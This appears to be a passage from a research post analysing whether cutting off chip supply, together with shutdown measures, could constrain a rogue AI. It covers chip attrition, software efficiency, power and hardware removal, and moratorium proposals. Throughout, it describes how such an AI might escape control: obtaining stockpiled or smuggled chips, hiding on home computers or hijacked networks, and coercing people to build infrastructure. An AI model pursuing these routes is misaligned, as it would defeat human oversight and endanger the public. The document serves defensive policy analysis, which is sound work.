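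The AI might also obtain chips that have already been sold. Barnett considers these much harder to track than the production of new AI chips, which takes place in a few factories. He warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might not let inspectors count the ones in military data centers. Smuggled chips may not appear in any records. Even if most chips stay in large, well-known sites, a small untracked share of a growing stock can be many chips. For example, one in a thousand out of 50 million is 50,000 chips.

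An AI could also obtain chips that are waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, companies had bought 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents that were not yet running. If an AI obtained 1% of the lower estimate, it would have 40,000 spares, enough to replace the losses of a 100,000-chip cluster for more than four years. Chip makers also hold unsold inventory, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not count.

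Gaming GPUs are the most widely scattered source of chips, and Epoch AI doesn't include them in its totals. They are easy to obtain, and one card can run a small model. A large model is harder to run because a one-terabyte file would need more than 40 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and ordinary connections between homes or offices are much slower than the links inside a data center. Gaming cards could therefore keep a small model running almost indefinitely but would be poor replacements for a training cluster.

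People could stop new chips from leaking to the AI by closing the factories. But the AI could still obtain chips already sold, and people would lose their main advantage over an AI trying to hold its position, which is that they can keep adding computing power. If the AI was competing with them, they would probably do better to keep producing chips and accept a small leak. If it only wanted to survive, neither choice would put it under much pressure.

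### Values of slack for scenarios

Starting values of 1, 10 and 1,000 cover a useful range for an AI with a fixed task.

| | Slack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | One developer's million chips, all needed to build a chip supply |
| Middle | 10 | A cluster of 100,000 that has to run 1,000 copies at 10 chips each |
| High | 1,000 | The same cluster when 10 copies are enough |

The middle value is a judgment about an AI that wants to do more than survive but isn't yet trying to replace human industry. If the value is below 1, people only need to keep the AI from catching up. Values far above 1,000 are possible for an AI that only wants to keep a few copies running. None of these values fits an AI trying to hold its position, because the number of chips it needs isn't fixed.

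## Which rates would let control of replacement bind

Each year, an AI's slack is multiplied by (1 − a) × G, where 1 − a is the share of chips that survive and G is the efficiency factor. Slack shrinks when this product is below 1. The table shows the product for the estimated ranges. An efficiency factor of 1.2 or 1.5 suits an AI that has to make its own discoveries, while 2.5 is the rate developers have achieved with growing staff and computing.

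| Yearly loss | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (best guess for chips alone) | 1.18 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| 9% (high estimate for chips alone) | 1.09 | 1.37 | 2.28 |
| 22% (unrepaired servers, 2% a month) | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.96 |
| 30% (mean chip life of 2.8 years) | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 46% (unrepaired servers, 5% a month) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.35 |

Ordinary chip wear never outpaces software improvement at these rates. Even with the highest chip losses and the slowest software improvement, slack grows by 9% a year. With an annual chip loss of 2%, wear would outpace software gains only if efficiency grew by less than about 2% a year.

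The 30% row comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. It sets the yearly depreciation of computing at 0.3, based on an average time to failure of about 2.8 years for GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. That average is hard to reconcile with Titan's survival curves. If GPUs with a mean life of 2.8 years failed at a constant rate, only 34% would last three years, but over 95% of those in Titan's bottom cage did. The average may mostly cover GPUs that failed and leave out those that survived. Even if chips did wear out at 30% a year, an AI whose software improved 1.5-fold a year would still gain slack.

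### After the gains run out

Suppose software efficiency has a ceiling and the AI reaches it before its chips run short. Denial of replacements then binds once the surviving share of its chips falls below 1/(slack × ceiling). The next table gives the years from the cutoff until that happens. A product of 10 could mean a slack of 1 (no spare chips) and a ceiling of 10. A slack of 10 and a ceiling of 100 give 1,000, and raising the slack to 1,000 gives 100,000.

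| How the AI loses chips | Slack × ceiling = 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year throughout | 24 years | 73 | 122 |
| 2% a year for six years, then 15% | 19 | 48 | 76 |
| Wear-out concentrated near ten years | 13 | 19 | 23 |
| 5% a month, with no repairs | 4 | 11 | 19 |

The wear-out row uses a Weibull model with a shape of 3 and a time scale of 10 years, so half the chips have failed by about year 9 and only one in 3,000 still works at year 20. If a constant 2% of the remaining chips failed each year, a case that isn't in the table, the AI would last 114 years at a product of 10 and 570 years at a product of 100,000.

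These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has observed AI chips for long enough to confirm any of the patterns. The last column is especially sensitive to small changes, because an AI with 100,000 chips that can manage on a hundred-thousandth of them is down to its last chip, and a single spare would change the answer. The bottom row also assumes that software improves quickly enough, since an AI with no spare chips that lost 46% of them a year would run short at once unless its efficiency grew at least 1.85-fold a year.

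The most important input is how the failure rate changes with age. With the time scale still at 10 years, a constant failure rate would raise the third row from 13 and 23 years to 23 and 115. The efficiency ceiling is far more uncertain than anything known about chips, but how much it matters also depends on this pattern. If the AI's chips wear out together, raising the product from 10 to 100,000 gives it less than ten more years, compared with nearly a century at a constant 9% annual loss.

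Titan is a real example of losses concentrated in time. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, the machine's GPUs started failing in 2016, after about four years of service, because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards. GPUs failed more often if they were poorly cooled or if the scheduling software used them to fill gaps between large jobs. The laboratory calls the failure mode unexpected. So a fault in a cheap part can disable many expensive chips, and early failure records may give no warning. But an AI with a few technicians could probably replace the resistors, which are far easier to obtain than GPUs, so this kind of wear would limit it less than damage inside the chip would.

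The wear-out row also assumes that the AI runs all its chips from the start. An AI that could manage with most of them switched off would last much longer.

### Whether the shortage comes in time

A shortage constrains the AI only if it arrives before the AI can make replacements as fast as it loses chips. Cotra forecasts that a self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In that time, only one of the twelve entries in the table produces a shortage, the one for an AI with a product of 10 and no repairs. Lee's forecast gives chip denial much longer to work, with a probability under 10% within twenty years and a median of fifty years. Six of the entries fall within 20 years and nine within 50. Even on Lee's forecast, an AI with a product of 100,000 and a constant 9% loss would probably have its own factories before a shortage arrived.

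These forecasts don't apply directly to an AI under chip denial. They assume that companies keep automating chipmaking, and an AI in open conflict with people would lose much of that help. But this AI doesn't need full self-sufficiency, since a small supply of chips is enough and it can still use people. Cotra notes that AIs could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

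The forecasts also start from 2026, while the table starts from whenever people cut off the chip supply. Suppose companies are on course to automate the whole chip industry by 2036. An AI cut off in 2027 would be nine years short of full automation, and one cut off in 2034 would be only two years short. Cutting off the supply therefore becomes less useful with every year of ordinary commercial automation, even if no AI has yet done anything wrong.

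Estimates of how long a country would take to copy the chip industry provide another comparison. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates that even technologically advanced countries would need over a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. These are guesses about states with millions of willing workers. An AI could be quicker if it had captured a working factory, and would surely be slower if it had a few hundred clumsy robots. If a decade is roughly right, the entries of 11 and 13 years are too close to it to tell whether control of replacement would bind.

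The AI might also find a way around chip factories, and measurements of GPU failures can't show how likely that is or how long it would take. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss AIs that direct humans and robots in laboratory research and eventually produce tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Cotra thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it could need a new technological paradigm that takes decades to develop.

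People could find out more about how much time they have. Cotra wants a map of everything that keeps today's AI systems running, including how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs, and wants it updated as automation spreads. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in cheap, reliable robots would count against his view even if the robots' hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

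### When people keep adding chips

An AI that has to hold its position against people can run short of computing much sooner. Suppose it needs a tenth as much as people have and starts with as much as they do, so its slack is 10. The table assumes both sides use the same software, so their efficiency gains cancel.

| Yearly growth of human-held chips | No AI chips fail | 2% fail a year | 9% fail a year |
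|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 24 | 20 | 12 |

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the AI runs short within about two and a half years, and even a 9% annual loss of chips brings this forward by only about three months. Wear matters more when human factories are slow, and at 10% growth it can halve the time until the AI runs short. Even then, the AI would still be running. After two and a half years at a 2% annual loss, it would have 95% of its original chips, and with better software they would do more work than before.

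Losing ground in this way matters when the result depends on who has more computing power, as it might in a contest to find and repair security flaws before the other side can exploit them. It matters much less if the AI needs only a fixed number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, makes a similar argument for tracking down old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them: the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. The absolute number also matters for an AI that is only waiting for an opportunity.

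Software gains that the AI keeps to itself could also protect it. If human-held chips grew 2.5-fold a year and the AI lost 2% of its own, it would need an efficiency factor about 2.6 times the human one to keep its slack, for example 3.9 against 1.5. That is well above the estimated range for an AI doing its own research. If human-held chips grew 30% a year, a far smaller lead would be enough.

If the AI can break into the new chips, it needs one in every 11 to stay at a tenth of the computing people control. If it took a larger share, continued production would strengthen its position, and people would do better to close the factories. Both sides' stocks would then wear out. If both kept up with repairs, the AI's slack would not change. If only people could do repairs, the AI might lose 22% of its servers a year while people lost 2%, and a slack of 10 would last about ten years.

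### Adding to the losses

People could切 switch off or remove an AI's chips instead of waiting for them to fail. Losing nine tenths of its chips this way would cut the AI's slack tenfold in a day, as much as 24 years of wear at 9% a year or 114 years at 2%. To push the AI below its need without any further wear, people would have to remove 90% of its chips at a product of 10, 99.9% at 1,000, and 99.999% at 100,000, which amounts to finding every chip.

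Removing some of the AI's chips works better in combination with the other measures. At a product of 1,000, an AI that lost 5% of its servers a month and made no repairs would last 11 years. If people first removed 99% of its chips, it would last under four years.

Removal is fairly simple if people know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a whole data center from its main and backup power. Outsiders could probably confirm this from the data center's electricity use, knowledge of its generators, and perhaps thermal images. Operators could instead unplug only the AI chips, and cameras or inspectors could verify that they had. Hospitals and banks with computers in the same building could then keep using them, but someone would have to get inside.

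*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures for shutting down a rogue AI in an emergency. Authorities would first have to find its hardware, for instance by tracing internet addresses. At best, the AI is in a few data centers that are easy to find and switch off, but at worst it is on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, and tracking it down may be effectively impossible. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check customers' identities to make it harder for the AI to spread, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with it. The paper's last resorts include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, though even high-altitude pulses might fail because some data centers have shielding.

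States could also destroy a known site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is about countries deterring each other from racing to build powerful AI, argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would raise a project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars and make later expansion prohibitively difficult. An AI in an ordinary data center would be just as exposed. But the building would belong to a company, perhaps in another country, and the host government might not believe that an AI had taken it over.

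A large AI would find it hard to replace its power supply discreetly. According to the companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators takes about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20. Anyone watching the road would notice these deliveries. At that rate, an AI on 100 chips would need a truck only about every 100 days. Cutting the power also doesn't damage the chips, so people would have to keep it off or remove the chips.

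Chip makers could build an expiry date into new chips. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, cites a proposal for a security module that lets a chip work only while it has a regularly renewed license key. If nobody could bypass the module, a chip with a one-month license would last at most a month after people stopped renewing it, whatever its physical life. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that mechanisms that can resist an adversary may be difficult to design. If every chip sold from the end of 2026 had a license, licensed chips would make up 84% of computing power after two years of 2.5-fold annual growth. But the AI could still use whatever was left of the 50 million H100 equivalents sold before then, which would not need a license.

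Governments don't yet have clear powers to do much of this. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where somebody could interrupt a running AI system, and finds no legal instrument in force for three of them: the servers, the chips and the power supply. Export controls cover who may acquire chips, not who may run them. The paper also notes that existing proposals don't specify the order in which to apply their measures. The order could decide the outcome for an AI with copies at several sites, since losing one site would warn it to move from the others.

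### Limiting efficiency research

People could also try to slow the AI's software gains by no longer publishing research or releasing models, which might lower its efficiency factor from 2.5 to between 1.2 and 1.5. Its break-even attrition would then fall from 60% to between 17% and 33%. Ordinary chip wear is below all these figures, so the slowdown would make no difference there, but it could be decisive against an AI without repairs. At a loss of 46% a year, slack grows by 35% annually with a factor of 2.5 but shrinks by 19% with a factor of 1.5.

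Stopping efficiency research could backfire when the AI is competing with people. Suppose human-held chips grow by 30% a year and the AI loses 9% of its own each year. If human efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, the AI must improve its own efficiency 2.1-fold a year to keep its slack. If people stop the research, the AI needs only a 1.4-fold improvement. People would then do better to continue the research and keep the results on machines the AI can't reach.

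*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that laws and social pressure could slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, though it allows that conservative estimates could be much higher. Most of these people would obey a ban, but an AI doing its own research would not. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the work.

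### Two plans for halting AI development

Researchers at MIRI have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether controlling chips is enough. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues proposed a moratorium on producing new AI chips. They wrote that governing existing chips and restricting research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". A year later, Barnett wrote that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

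The moratorium freezes the world's supply of computing, on the premise that the chips needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. The paper cites forecasts that AI computing will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early freeze could leave developers far short of the chips they would need. Barnett's later plan instead lets factories keep producing chips, as long as the chips go to monitored data centers, and prohibits only training runs above a set size. Better software undermines that limit, because a run below it can produce a more capable model each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the computing needed to train a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 in three months.

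The claim that the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades is harder to support. Suppose dangerous AI requires 100 times as much computing power as exists when production stops. If software improved threefold a year, it would close that gap in about four years, and a 20-year delay would require a gap of 3.5 billion times. If freezing hardware slowed software improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, closing the 100-fold gap would take 25 years. The moratorium could therefore cause a delay of decades without limits on research only if software progress depends heavily on growing computing power. The experiments on transformers give some reason to think it does, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests otherwise and recommends combining limits on computing with legal measures.

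Neither plan relies on chips wearing out. If software efficiency triples each year, losing 9% of chips a year would extend the four-year delay by only about five months. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.2 each year, the same loss would extend the 25-year delay to 52 years.

Both plans depend on limiting the computing available for training, which cannot protect people from an AI that is already trained and at large. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to focus on inference. A moratorium could still keep new chips from leaking to the AI and make it harder to train a much larger successor, but people would give up the growth in their own stock of chips.

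Last-minute Wake-up, another plan in the 2025 paper, is closer to this case. Governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency first, using measures like those for finding and shutting down a rogue AI, and then set up worldwide monitoring of chips and limits on research. In that order, the shutdown removes most of the AI's chips within days or weeks, and control of replacements only has to keep the AI from getting them back, which is easier.
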